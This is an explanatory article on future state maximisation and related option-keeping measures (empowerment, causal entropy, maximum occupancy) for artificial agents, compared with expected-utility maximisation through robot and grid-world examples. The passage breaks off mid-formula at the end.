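# Future state maximisation as a decision rule for artificial agents, compared with expected-utility maximisation

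## Choosing when the future cannot be predicted

Future state maximisation (FSX) is a decision rule under which an artificial agent, such as a robot or simulated animal, chooses the action that leaves the most future states within its reach up to a fixed horizon. The agent needs no stated goal. The University of Warwick's *Future State Maximisation (FSM)* paraphrases the rule as "Keep your options open" and gives everyday examples of it, such as a car, which lets its owner get to more places, and a degree, which lets its holder take more kinds of job. Researchers have used FSX and closely related rules to steer simulated flocks, cars and pendulums.

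Suppose a hospital courier robot starts its shift in a lift lobby before its first order has come in. It is blocking the lift doors, so it must move now. One exit leads to a charging bay with no other way out, and the other leads to a hall that opens onto two wards and a pharmacy. Under FSX, the robot enters the hall because it can reach more places from there.

### The parts of the decision

A *state* is a complete description of the agent's situation at one moment, as its model represents it. For the courier a state is simply the room it is in. An *action* is a move open to the agent in a given state. Two moves in a row produce this decision tree:

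```
lobby
├── go to charging bay
│     ├── stay ............ charging bay
│     └── go back ......... lobby
└── go to hall
      ├── stay ............ hall
      ├── go back ......... lobby
      ├── enter ward A .... ward A
      ├── enter ward B .... ward B
      └── enter pharmacy .. pharmacy
```

The charging-bay branch holds two distinct states and the hall branch five.

The *horizon* is the number of steps the agent looks ahead, here two. The designer chooses it, and the choice can change the robot's decision. With a horizon of one, each branch holds a single state, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. With a horizon of four, the robot has time to leave the charging bay and reach any room in the building, so both branches hold all six states and tie again.

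A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as "in the hall, enter the pharmacy; in the pharmacy, stay". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a paper on arguments that artificial agents tend to seek power, defines state B as reachable from state A if some policy leads from A to B.

To fill in the tree, the agent needs a *model* that predicts which state follows from a given state and action. Plakolb and Strelkovskii (2023), in *Applicability of the Future State Maximization Paradigm to Agent-Based Modeling*, write the model as a function, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, and note that $f$ does not have to be perfect or deterministic. In their simulation, each car predicts that every other car will continue along its recent path. A car that tried to work out the others' plans would also have to work out what they predict about it, and so on indefinitely. Charlesworth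 and Turner (2019), in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, use an equally crude forecast in the simplest version of their simulated flock.

Someone also has to decide when two states count as different. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, give the example of a reader who turns the page of a book with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same result if only the visible page matters, but different results if the feeling in each hand matters too. Similarly, a courier would count a different number of states in the same building if its state included its battery level as well as its room.

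FSX does not use a *reward*, a number that a designer attaches to states or actions to tell an agent what to pursue. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, describe engineered rewards and expert demonstrations as still the standard framework for training artificial agents. They object that such signals fit only one task, are hard to design and lead to brittle solutions. Two decades earlier, Klyubin and colleagues made much the same complaint, that designers must write and adjust a utility function for each new system. The complaint is fair, but FSX only reduces the design work, because a designer still has to specify the states and the horizon.

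### Expected utility and what it requires

The usual rule for choice under uncertainty is to maximise *expected utility*, the sum of the utilities of an action's outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For an action $a$ with possible outcomes $s$,

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

where $P(s \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $s$ if the agent takes action $a$, and $U(s)$ is a number for how good that outcome is. The agent works out the sum for every available action and takes the action with the largest. Ortega (2010), in *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, describes this as the standard principle for designing autonomous systems. In full he calls it maximum *subjective* expected utility, because the probabilities are degrees of belief. In his notation a utility attaches to a whole sequence of actions and observations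 up to the horizon. Designers often build such a utility step by step, by adding up rewards.

Suppose the hospital's records show that the first order of a shift is a pharmacy run on 20% of days and a battery collection from the charging bay on the other 80%. If the robot is already on the right side of the lobby when the order comes, it finishes early, with a utility of 10. On the wrong side it has to double back, with a utility of 2. Then

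- charging bay: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4
- hall: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6

An expected-utility maximiser goes to the charging bay, even though that branch has two states and the hall's has five. The hall's extra rooms add little expected utility because orders rarely come from them.

Small differences in the inputs can change the answer. If a late pharmacy run means that a patient misses a dose, and its utility is therefore lowered from 2 to −20, the charging bay scores 4 and still beats the hall's 3.6. If the probability of a pharmacy run also rises from 20% to 25%, the charging bay's score falls to 2.5 and the hall's rises to 4. A designer using the formula therefore has to supply a probability and a utility for every outcome, and in a close case has to get both nearly right.

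Expected-utility maximisers can also have reason to keep options open. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats the search for information as a move to a *chance node*, a point in the tree where the world, not the agent, determines which branch comes next. The agent then faces its original choice again with more information. If the courier could wait in the lobby without penalty until the order arrived, it would always go to the right side and score 10, compared with 8.4 for its best choice without that information. In the hospital, however, waiting has a drawback because the courier blocks the lifts. The paper acknowledges that such trade-offs are normal, since most actions, if not all, close off something that another action would have left open.

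### Risk and deep uncertainty

With reliable records, the courier faces ordinary risk. The possible orders are listed and each has a known probability, like the numbers on a roulette wheel. Under *deep uncertainty*, the probabilities of outcomes, the model of the world or the values to apply are unknown or disputed.

In intermediate cases, a hospital manager might be able to rank the orders by likelihood without assigning them probabilities. Sometimes a ranking is enough. With the courier's first set of utilities, the charging bay is the better choice whenever the battery order is more likely. With the −20 included, a ranking is no longer enough, because the better choice switches at a pharmacy probability of about 21%. Analysts call uncertainty "deep" when a chooser can list what might happen but cannot rank the possibilities by likelihood, or cannot complete the list.

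Sometimes only the probabilities are missing. A newly opened hospital has no records, so its manager knows that both kinds of order occur but not how often. The floor plan and the robot's purpose are clear. Counting options doesn't require the probabilities of orders, so the robot can apply FSX here without guessing them.

Many decision theorists would deny that the manager is stuck. They rely on a theorem of the statistician Leonard Savage, which shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility for some set of probabilities and utilities. Ortega takes these axioms as his definition of rationality. On this view the manager does have a probability for the pharmacy run, even if she can't state it, and the bets she would accept would reveal it. But obeying the axioms would only make her choices consistent, not make her probability accurate, and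 a number she produces under pressure may carry no information about the hospital. Because the decision switches at 21%, a guess of 15% sends the robot to the charging bay and a guess of 30% sends it to the hall, and she has no grounds for preferring either guess.

A faulty model causes a different problem. Suppose the wards and the pharmacy stay locked until seven, but the robot's map does not show this. The robot counts five states in the hall branch when there are really two, the hall and the lobby, which is no more than in the charging-bay branch. FSX does not protect against this error. The University of Warwick page lists the accuracy of the model and the horizon as the two main factors in the quality of an FSX decision. An expected-utility maximiser may do better here because it can assign a probability to the doors being locked, which a plain count of states cannot include.

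People may also not know what they will want. If the hospital bought the robot before deciding whether it will carry medicines, meals or linen, nobody can write down $U(s)$. Pezzulo and Rigoli (2011) point out in *The value of foresight* that traditional theories of decision-making tie the value of an outcome to the chooser's current motivational state, and so ignore people's capacity to look ahead, as when someone who has just had a large lunch buys food for dinner.

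FSX fits this last case best, and a theorem by Turner and colleagues, set out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives it some support. Roughly, if the futures open from one state include a copy of the futures open from another, the first state leaves the agent at least as well placed under most reward functions. This seems to apply to a robot with no task yet, since its reward function is still unknown. But hospitals do not pick tasks at random, and "most reward functions" may not include the ones a hospital would plausibly choose. For example, the courier with a battery order on 80% of days was better off on the side with fewer rooms.

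Advocates also appeal to games. Charlesworth and Turner observe that chess players feel their options narrow as they lose. Klyubin and colleagues cite the board game Othello, where strategy advanced sharply once players discovered that, other things being equal, they should seek more "mobility", the number of moves open to a player. Both games have a fixed winning condition, and mobility serves as a proxy for that existing goal. The examples are therefore good evidence that counting options is a useful rule of thumb, but much weaker evidence that it can replace a goal.

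### Origin of the name

The first methods now called future state maximisation predate the name. Klyubin and colleagues, at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced *empowerment* in 2005 as a measure, in bits, of an agent's control over what it later senses. In April 2013, Wissner-Gross and Freer published *Causal Entropic Forces*, which gave a formulation from physics concerning the diversity of paths open to a system. Charlesworth and Turner, at the University of Warwick, used the name "Future State Maximisation" (FSM) in 2019.

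In 2020 Hornischer, Plakolb, Jäger and Füllsack made "future state maximisation", which they abbreviated to FSX, an umbrella term for a family of related principles, and linked it to an ethical imperative of the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster. Since then, FSX has meant either that family or the specific rule of keeping the most future states within reach.

The wider sense drew criticism immediately. *The relationship of future state maximization and von Foerster's ethical imperative*, a commentary published in *Constructivist Foundations* in November 2020, uses research on empowerment to challenge both the umbrella term and the link to von Foerster. Plakolb and Strelkovskii kept the term in 2023 but acknowledged that the methods it covers differ significantly. They credit the term to the 2020 article in one passage and to Charlesworth and Turner in another. Charlesworth and Turner's 2019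 paper uses the name for its own principle and cites empowerment and causal entropic forces as related work, so the 2020 article is the more likely source of the umbrella term.

Researchers still use the term FSM in different ways. In a 2026 paper, Shah and colleagues, who include Polani, one of the originators of empowerment, use it to mean only the approach of Charlesworth and Turner. They see a large overlap between FSM and empowerment, but in their simulations agents form a single aligned flock under FSM and split into two bands heading in opposite directions under empowerment. A result for one member of the family may therefore not hold for another.

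## The rule: keep the most future states within reach

At every step, an agent under FSX uses its model to predict where each available action could lead. For each action, it lists the distinct states it could reach within the horizon. It then carries out the action with the longest list, discards all the lists and starts again from its new state.

In symbols, let $R_k(s)$ be the set of distinct states the agent can reach from state $s$ in at most $k$ steps, including $s$ itself. With a horizon of $\tau$ steps, the action under consideration uses up one step and leaves $\tau - 1$. The option count of action $a$ in the current state $s_t$ is therefore

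$$N(a) = \left| R_{\tau-1}\big(f(s_t, a)\big) \right|$$

where $f$ is the agent's model and the vertical bars mean "the number of states in". The agent takes the action with the largest $N(a)$.

Charlesworth and Turner illustrate the count with an agent that has four visual sensors and two possible actions. A state is a row of four digits, with a 1 for each sensor that has another agent in view and a 0 for each that does not. The first action leads to the states 1010, 1000, 1000 and 1010. The second leads to 1010, 1000, 1100 and 1011. The agent takes the second action because it leads to four distinct states, while the first leads to two.

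The agent will never visit most of the states it counts, because it follows only one path. After each step, it counts again over a horizon that has moved forward with it. It can therefore stay still indefinitely while a very large number of states remain within reach. FSX differs in this way from an exploration rule, which would move the agent to new states.

Charlesworth and Turner use the plain count of distinct states. Plakolb (2020), in *Using the Future State Maximization paradigm*, found no clear definition of a single FSX algorithm. The plain count works best when actions have predictable results. If actions sometimes have unintended results, a count of every state that might result includes some the agent cannot bring about on purpose, which is one reason to measure control instead.

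### An agent on a 10 by 10 grid

An agent stands on an empty ten-by-ten grid of square cells with walls around the outside. Its five actions are to move one cell up, down, left or right, or to stay where it is. If it tries to move into a wall, it stays in place. The state is the cell it occupies.

The number of cells within reach depends on how many walls are near.

| Steps available | From the centre | From the middle of an edge | From a corner |
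|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 13 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 25 | 16 | 10 |

From the centre, the cells reachable in three steps form a diamond of 25 cells. Starting at an edge cuts off 9 of them, and starting in a corner cuts off 15. In $k$ steps, the agent can reach $2k^2+2k+1$ cells from the centre, $(k+1)^2$ from an edge and $(k+1)(k+2)/2$ from a corner, as long as no other wall cuts into the diamond.

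Now give the agent a horizon of three. Each action uses one step, so the agent compares its possible next cells by how many cells lie within two steps of each. These are the two-step counts for the top left quarter of the grid, with the corner of the room at the top left:

```
 6    8    9    9    9
 8   11   12   12   12
 9   12   13   13   13
 9   12   13   13   13
 9   12   13   13   13
```

An agent that starts in the corner can stay, for a count of 6, or step along either wall, for a count of 8, so it steps along a wall. From there it can continue along the wall, for a count of 9, or turn inwards, for a count of 11, so it turns inwards. Two more steps take it through a cell with a count of 12 to one with a count of 13. The agent reaches the middle without being told that the middle is good, because it moves towards higher counts and the walls lower the counts of nearby cells.

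However, the agent does not go all the way to the middle. The cells with a count of 13 form a six-by-six block, and inside it every action that keeps the agent in the block ties for the highest count. FSX does not rank tied actions, so the designer has to add a tie-breaking rule. If the agent picks at random, it wanders over those 36 cells.

With a longer horizon, the agent moves closer to the centre. With four steps left after the first action, only the four central cells have the highest count. But opposite corners are 18 steps apart, so with 18 steps left after the first action the agent can reach all 100 cells from anywhere, and even a corner ties with the centre. The agent therefore drifts to the middle only when its horizon is long enough for the walls to limit how many cells it can reach, but too short for it to reach every cell from anywhere.

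### Sampling the future with walkers

Five actions give 625 sequences over four steps, almost ten million over ten and about 244 million over twelve. This growth is harmless on the grid because most sequences end in the same few cells. A program can list the cells it has reached, which never number more than 100, and ignore any path that returns to one.

This saving disappears when paths rarely meet. If the hospital courier's state includes whether each of 20 doors is open or shut, the doors alone have over a million combinations. In Charlesworth and Turner's simulated flock of 50, each agent has five actions and looks four steps ahead, so its decision tree has 780 nodes. At every node the program must work out what the agent would see of the other 49, which makes 39,000 views for the whole flock at each time step. With a horizon of twelve steps, a single agent's tree would have about 305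 million nodes.

Continuous states cause a worse problem than the amount of computation. If a state is an exact position, two paths almost never end in the same state. Every node in the tree is then distinct, and each action leads to the same number of nodes, so all the actions tie. Charlesworth and Turner's agents move on a continuous plane but avoid this because their states are views through 40 on-or-off sensors, and many positions produce the same view.

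Many FSX programs therefore sample the future with *walkers*, simulated copies of the agent that each follow one random path. As Plakolb and Strelkovskii describe the method, every walker starts in the agent's current state, takes a random first action and records it, then keeps taking random actions until it reaches the horizon. The program can then match each walker's end state to its first action without working through the entire tree.

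A small sample can be enough, because the agent only needs to rank positions. When 25 walkers take two steps from the centre of the grid, on average they land on between 10 and 11 of the 13 reachable cells. From a corner, they land on about 5 of the 6. Both figures are too low, but the centre's is still well above the corner's.

Random walkers do not spread evenly. Over two steps from the centre, a walker has a 20% chance of finishing where it began, because it can either stay put twice or step out and back. It has only a 4% chance of finishing two cells to the right, because only one sequence of moves leads there. Walkers reach the farthest cells even less often as the horizon grows, and the chance of ten straight steps to the right is about one in ten million. Plakolb and Strelkovskii suspect this kind of thinning in their traffic simulation, where collision damage rose slightly as the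 horizon grew. They suggest that the density of walkers at the horizon falls exponentially as the number of states to scan increases. A designer who extends the horizon therefore needs many more walkers to cover it equally well.

The final choice also differs from a plain count. In the version Plakolb and Strelkovskii describe, walkers that hit an obstacle drop out and are replaced by copies of survivors. If the actions are discrete, the agent takes the first action shared by most of the remaining walkers. This favours actions with many survivable futures, which may not be the actions with the most distinct futures. If the actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, the agent takes the average of the walkers' first actions. But if half the surviving walkers swerve left around a post and half swerve right, the average steers the agent straight into it.

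### Learning the map

So far the agent has had a correct map. Suppose instead that it starts on the 10 by 10 grid without knowing where the walls are. It makes random moves, and a neural network learns from them to predict which state follows a given state and action. The agent then uses these predictions to count its options. It needs no reward at any stage, because the network learns only from what happened after each move.

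The network learns about walls from only about 8% of random moves, because just 40 of the grid's 500 combinations of cell and action involve a step into a wall. Yet on an empty floor, only the walls make one cell better than another. A network that has not learned about them predicts that 13 cells are within two steps of every cell, including the corners, so the agent has no reason to leave a corner.

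While the network still predicts moves poorly, looking three steps ahead may serve the agent better than looking five, even though the longer look-ahead includes everything in the shorter one. Each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction, so a mistake at the second step carries into every later step on that path. Suppose the network gets 80% of single moves right and its errors are independent. It then predicts a three-step path correctly about 51% of the time and a five-step path about 33% of the time. At 99% accuracy, the figures are 97% and 95%, so looking further ahead adds little error.

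A longer look-ahead also depends on more of the map. From the centre of the 10 by 10 grid, an agent can reach 25 cells within three steps and 59 within five. A map error four or five steps away can therefore affect only the five-step count.

Errors compound when any agent plans with a learned model, but counting future states makes some of them more harmful. As with the courier and the locked wards, a plain count includes nonexistent states in full, and FSX then selects the action with the highest count. Errors that add states are therefore more likely to change the agent's behaviour than errors that omit them. Starting with a short horizon and lengthening it as the model improves can limit the damage.

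### A small room nearby and a large hall further off

Even with a perfect map, an agent's choice can depend on its horizon. Suppose the agent stands at a junction between two routes. One step to the left is a 3 by 3 room with its entrance in the middle of one side. To the right is a corridor three cells long, which opens into the fifth cell along one side of a 10 by 10 hall. The agent has the same five actions as before.

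With a horizon of three, a step to the left leaves nine cells within reach: seven in the room, the junction and the first cell of the corridor. A step to the right leaves only five: the corridor, the junction and the room's entrance. The agent goes left. The counts change quickly as the horizon grows:

| Horizon | Option count, left (room) | Option count, right (corridor) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
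| 3 | 9 | 5 | room |
| 4 | 12 | 9 | room |
| 5 | 13 | 15 | corridor |
| 12 | 58 | 78 | corridor |
| 20 | 113 | 113 | tie |

At a horizon of 12, the agent chooses the corridor by a wide margin, because stepping into the corridor leaves it two steps closer to the hall than stepping into the room. At a horizon of 20, it has time to go anywhere from either side.

The agent with the short horizon never leaves the room, even if it repeats the count at each step. Once inside, it moves to the centre cell, where its option count rises to 10, and stays there because every move away lowers the count. A hall with eleven times as many cells as the room is a few steps away.

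Sampling would make the hall even harder to find. Only one walker in 625 takes the direct four-step route from the junction into the hall, and a small batch could easily contain none that get far inside.

Charlesworth and Turner had a similar problem with their flock. With 50 agents and a horizon shorter than four steps, the group became less stable and agents broke away more and more often. If the agents started too far apart, or facing in too many directions, none of their decision trees extended far enough to include a cohesive flock, and they typically split into smaller groups. A longer horizon made the flock less sensitive to its starting conditions.

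The best horizon depends on when the agent will need its options, so the longest one the computer can manage is not always best. At the junction, the room is the better choice if an order will arrive after three moves, because it offers more places to be by then, but the hall is better if the agent has twelve undisturbed moves. A plain count gives a state twelve steps away the same weight as a state one step away, so the designer can account for this timing only by choosing the horizon. Choosing it well requires some knowledge of the future, though far less than a probability for each outcome.

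### One cell or ten

The option count also depends on how finely the designer divides the world into states. In the earlier example of an empty 10 by 10 grid and an agent with a horizon of three, the designer could map the corner cell in more detail than the rest, as ten numbered floor tiles. If an agent entering the cell can stop on any of them, the corner now holds ten states instead of one, even though the room itself has not changed.

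Every cell within two steps of the corner gains nine options. The count for the cell diagonally next to the corner rises from 11 to 20. The agent previously left this cell for a neighbour with a count of 12, but now it stops there, because the next cell inwards is three steps from the corner and still has a count of 12. It does not enter the corner either, where the count is 15. The agent has no use for the ten tiles, but it stays beside them because it could reach all of them from there.

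Actions can tie when sensors give too much detail as well as too little, as Charlesworth and Turner's four-sensor example shows. With four sensors, one action led to two distinct states and the other to four. The actions tie at one state each if the designer keeps only the first sensor, because every state then reads as 1, and at four each if the designer adds enough sensors to tell every node apart. In their full simulation, Charlesworth and Turner also found that they had to avoid using so many sensors that all states became unique, or so few that the agents lost too much detail. Similar flocks formed across a broad range of settings between those limits, so the result did not depend on using exactly 40 sensors.

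They also tried replacing the plain count, which only distinguishes identical views from different ones, with a *continuous measure* of how similar the views are. Small flocks behaved almost identically under both methods. Larger ones moved in more varied ways under the continuous measure and were less likely to break up. A continuous measure should also help with the tiles, since ten spots within one cell are nearly the same place and would add little to the total. But the designer then has to decide what makes two states similar. A courier robot's designer might reasonably treat two neighbouring tiles as the same place, or as very different if one is in front of a fire door.

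Designers also decide which states to leave out. Charlesworth and Turner's agents are disks that can pass through one another without any physical effect. But when an agent predicts an overlap with another disk, it ends that branch of its tree and counts neither the overlap nor anything after it. With this rule, collisions were typically 100 to 1,000 times less frequent than in a control. Charlesworth and Turner point out that nothing in the simulation explicitly suppresses collisions. The rule still acts as a penalty, because without it an overlap would count as one more state and the agents would lose this reason to avoid one another.

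## Four ways to measure how many options an agent has

If one cell of the 10 by 10 grid is faulty, each of the agent's five actions there moves it to a random one of the grid's 100 cells. From an ordinary cell in the middle of the grid, the same five actions lead to five known cells. A plain count of the states one step away gives 100 for the faulty cell and 5 for the ordinary one. An agent under FSX therefore prefers the faulty cell, although its choice of action there doesn't affect where it lands.

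This preference would make the agent perform worse if it had a task. Suppose it is told to reach one of the 100 cells, all equally likely, in one move. It would succeed 5% of the time from the ordinary cell, because it can choose any of five cells to move to, but only 1% of the time from the faulty cell.

Researchers have proposed empowerment, causal entropy and the occupancy of future paths as alternatives to the count. All three are based on entropy, but they give different results for the faulty cell.

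### Entropy and mutual information

*Entropy* is a measure of uncertainty about an outcome, usually in bits. For an outcome $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. If there are $N$ equally likely outcomes, the entropy is $\log_2 N$. The agent's landing place from the faulty cell therefore has an entropy of $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits.

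*Mutual information* is the amount that one thing reveals about another. Suppose Ann puts a coin on a table, choosing heads or tails with equal probability, and Ben then looks at it. If nobody touches the coin in between, Ben learns her choice exactly, and the mutual information between her choice and what he sees is 1 bit. If somebody tosses the coin before Ben looks, what he sees still has an entropy of 1 bit, but it tells him nothing about what Ann chose, so the mutual information is 0. In symbols,

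$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

where $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains for someone who knows $X$. If somebody turns Ann's coin over 10% of the time, then $H(Y\mid X)$ is 0.47 bits and the mutual information is 0.53.

### Empowerment

To turn this into a measure of control, replace Ann's choice with the agent's actions and Ben's view with the agent's own later state. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, define the empowerment of an agent in its present situation as

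$$E = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n})$$

where $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions starting at time $t$, $S_{t+n}$ is what the agent's sensors register after the last of them, and $p(a^n)$ is a probability distribution over the possible sequences. Engineers call such a maximum the *capacity* of a channel, the most information that a line can carry with its usual noise.

Without the maximum, the result would depend on the agent's habits. If Ann always chooses heads, Ben learns nothing by looking, even though she could have chosen tails. Taking the maximum over every possible mix of actions makes $E$ depend only on what the agent could do. Klyubin and colleagues describe an agent that has a hundred actions but perceives the same result whichever one it takes. It has no control, so its empowerment is 0. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two states it can tell apart has an empowerment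 of 1 bit.

In a deterministic world, the agent's actions determine where it ends up, so the term $H(S_{t+n}\mid A^n)$ is 0 and the mutual information equals the entropy of the end state. That entropy is greatest when the agent makes every reachable end state equally likely, and its maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable end states. On the 10 by 10 grid, the two-step counts of 13, 9 and 6 for the centre, an edge and a corner therefore become 3.70, 3.17 and 2.58 bits. Klyubin and colleagues obtain the same formula for a grid without walls.

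The option count covers states reachable within $n$ steps, while empowerment covers states reachable after exactly $n$ steps, but these sets are identical if the agent can stay where it is. In a deterministic environment, empowerment is then the logarithm of the option count, so both measures rank states in the same order. Maximising empowerment is therefore the same rule as FSX with a plain count, apart from the units.

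Entropy and empowerment differ at the faulty cell. Knowing which action the agent took does not help predict where it will land, so $H(S_{t+n})$ and $H(S_{t+n}\mid A^n)$ are both 6.64 bits and empowerment is 0. The ordinary cell has five outcomes under the agent's control and an empowerment of $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, so an agent that maximises empowerment prefers it.

An action with a random result can still add to an agent's empowerment. Suppose an agent can stay where it is or jump at random to one of the other 99 cells. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it can choose between staying and jumping, and the jump counts as one option however many cells it could reach. Klyubin and colleagues point out that, more generally, an agent may treat all action sequences with the same distribution of results as a single action.

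Partial control gives an intermediate value. If the hospital courier is at a fork and its wheels send it down the wrong branch 10% of the time, its empowerment is 0.53 bits, equivalent to about 1.4 fully reliable options. At an error rate of 50%, its empowerment is 0. The plain count of options is two in both cases.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. In an open grid, five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. Klyubin and colleagues found that adding a box the agent could push raised empowerment near the box to as much as 7.79 bits, but only if the agent could sense the box's position. A designer who measures empowerment instead of counting states still has to decide which differences matter, as with the ten tiles in the corner of the room.

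### Causal entropy

Wissner-Gross and Freer, in *Causal Entropic Forces*, looked at whole paths and not just at where they lead. A path is the full sequence of states that a system passes through up to the horizon. The *causal entropy* of a starting state $x_0$ is the entropy of the distribution over these paths:

$$S(x_0) = -\sum_{\text{paths}} P(\text{path}\mid x_0)\,\log_2 P(\text{path}\mid x_0)$$

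For continuous states, an integral replaces the sum. The system then moves in the direction in which $S$ rises fastest, as if a force were pushing it:

$$F(x_0) \propto \nabla S(x_0)$$

*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), which extends the idea to groups, describes it as an argument from maximum ignorance. Since nobody knows which path the system will take, every available path gets the same probability. Causal entropy is then the logarithm of the number of paths. Over two steps on the 10 by 10 grid, there are 25 distinct paths from the centre, 17 from the middle of an edge and 11 from a corner, so the causal entropies are 4.64, 4.09 and 3.46 bits. This ranks the three positions in the same order as the option count.

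Counting paths and counting reachable states can rank situations differently, even in a deterministic world. Suppose an agent could be in one of four rooms, where each step lets it stay or move to any other room, or in a long corridor, where it can only stay, step forward or step back. In two steps it has 16 possible paths through the rooms but only 9 along the corridor, so a rule that counts paths favours the rooms. A rule that counts states favours the corridor, because the agent can end up in five places there but only four in the rooms.

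Both answers are plausible. If the agent will need to be in one particular place, it is better off where it can reach more places. But the extra paths through the rooms include spare routes. If a door jams, the agent can still reach all four rooms, while a single obstruction in the corridor cuts off everything beyond it.

With 18 steps left, the option count is the same from every cell on the grid. The path count is still lower from a corner, because an agent that starts there has fewer moves to choose from along the way, so an agent that counts paths would still head for the middle.

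At the faulty cell, however, causal entropy has the same defect as the plain count. The 100 possible landings are equally likely paths, so the cell scores 6.64 bits, compared with 2.32 for the ordinary cell. The measure does not distinguish futures the agent can choose from futures that happen to it by chance.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023), which Polani co-wrote, describes a version without this defect. In this "kicked" version, the agent selects only its first action, and the calculation excludes any later variation that the agent does not control. The agent then looks for actions to which its later trajectory is most sensitive, whereas under the original rule it seeks the widest spread of trajectories. The paper derives the kicked version as a special case of a generalised form of empowerment, in which the action sequence and the resulting trajectory can differ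 in length.

### Kappen's objection

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, a short critique of *Causal Entropic Forces*, argues that the proposed force is zero in the examples meant to demonstrate it. He considers a system that moves at each step by a predictable amount, which can depend on its position, plus a random jolt:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + f(t, x_t) + \xi_t$$

Suppose the jolts $\xi_t$ have the same spread everywhere. The entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. The predictable part $f$ shifts the possible next positions without spreading them out, so each step's entropy depends only on the jolts. Every starting position therefore has the same causal entropy.

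A board game works in the same way if a player rolls a die each turn and moves a counter that many squares along an endless track. Ten rolls have an entropy of 25.8 bits whichever square the counter starts on, even though the starting square affects where it can finish. If $S$ is the same everywhere, its slope is zero, and so is a force proportional to that slope. Kappen says that all of Wissner-Gross and Freer's examples have noise of this kind, so causal entropy cannot explain the intelligent behaviour they report.

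His proof works for time steps of any length. In continuous time the problem is different, because the path entropy diverges as the steps shrink towards zero and the formula has no definite value. Kappen suggests that this might be fixed by measuring the entropy of the system's paths relative to the paths of a reference system with different predictable motion. This *relative entropy* does depend on the starting state, so its slope could supply a force. But it also depends on the choice of reference system, and Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify one.

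Walls affect the grid differently from Wissner-Gross and Freer's particles. On the grid, a blocked move leaves the agent where it was, so several actions have the same result and their paths merge, which cuts 25 two-step paths down to 11. The particles bounce off walls elastically, and Kappen reasons that each rebounding path is a mirror image of one that would have carried on through the wall, so the rebound does not change the entropy. This seems to require the state to include the particle's velocity. If the state were position alone, a particle beside a wall could reach the same spot directly or off the wall, and those two paths would merge as they do on the grid. Walls that absorb particles would also make causal entropy vary with position, but Kappen points out that the behaviour would then be entirely due to the walls.

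His proof can also fail if part of the system is hidden, because it assumes that the state contains everything relevant to the next step. He allows that hidden variables might explain two of the more elaborate demonstrations, on tool use and social cooperation, but he does not think they can explain the simpler ones, a particle in a box and a pole balancing on a cart. He also notes that the original paper never mentions hidden variables as a requirement.

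In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, Canessa (2013) called it "only partially true" that the emergence of adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of accessible future paths, and compared the proposed force with one from a different thermodynamic model.

Kappen's argument makes it hard to treat causal entropy as a general physical force, because the formula yields a force only after someone adds constraints or a reference system. The argument does not rule out counting paths in a world of discrete states, where dead ends and blocked moves leave some positions with fewer paths than others.

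### The maximum occupancy principle

The most recent of the four measures does not rely on a force. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents act so as to occupy as many future paths of actions and states as they can. In their theory food is worth having only because it lets an animal keep moving. The value of state $s$ under policy $\pi$ is

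$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(\alpha H(A\mid s_t) + \beta H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\Big)\,\middle|\, s_0=s\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the paths the agent might follow. $H(A\mid s_t)$ is the entropy of the agent's own choice of action, and $H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)$ is the entropy of the next state for someone who knows that action. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each kind of entropy matters, with $\alpha$ above zero and $\beta$ at zero or above.

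The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, replaces the fixed horizon. With $\gamma = 0.9$, entropy ten steps ahead counts about 35% as much as entropy now. A designer still has to choose $\gamma$, but a small change in it does not suddenly make the agent count a whole hall that it had ignored.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure that fits their idea of occupancy. They require that a less probable path add more to occupancy, that the amount vary smoothly with the probability, and that the amount for a two-step path equal the sum of the amounts for its steps. Only $-\ln p$, up to a constant multiple, meets these conditions. For instance, a step with probability 1/2 adds 1 bit, a following step with probability 1/4 adds 2 bits, and the whole path, with probability 1/8, adds 3 bits. The proof establishes how to measure occupancy once someone has decided to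 pursue it. Additivity also lets a program calculate $V$ one step at a time. This is not possible with empowerment, because the mutual information of a path is not the sum of the mutual information of its steps.

An agent under this principle does not always take the action with the highest score. Its best policy spreads the choice across actions, in the proportions

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\beta H(S'\mid s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V^*(s')}{\alpha}\right)$$

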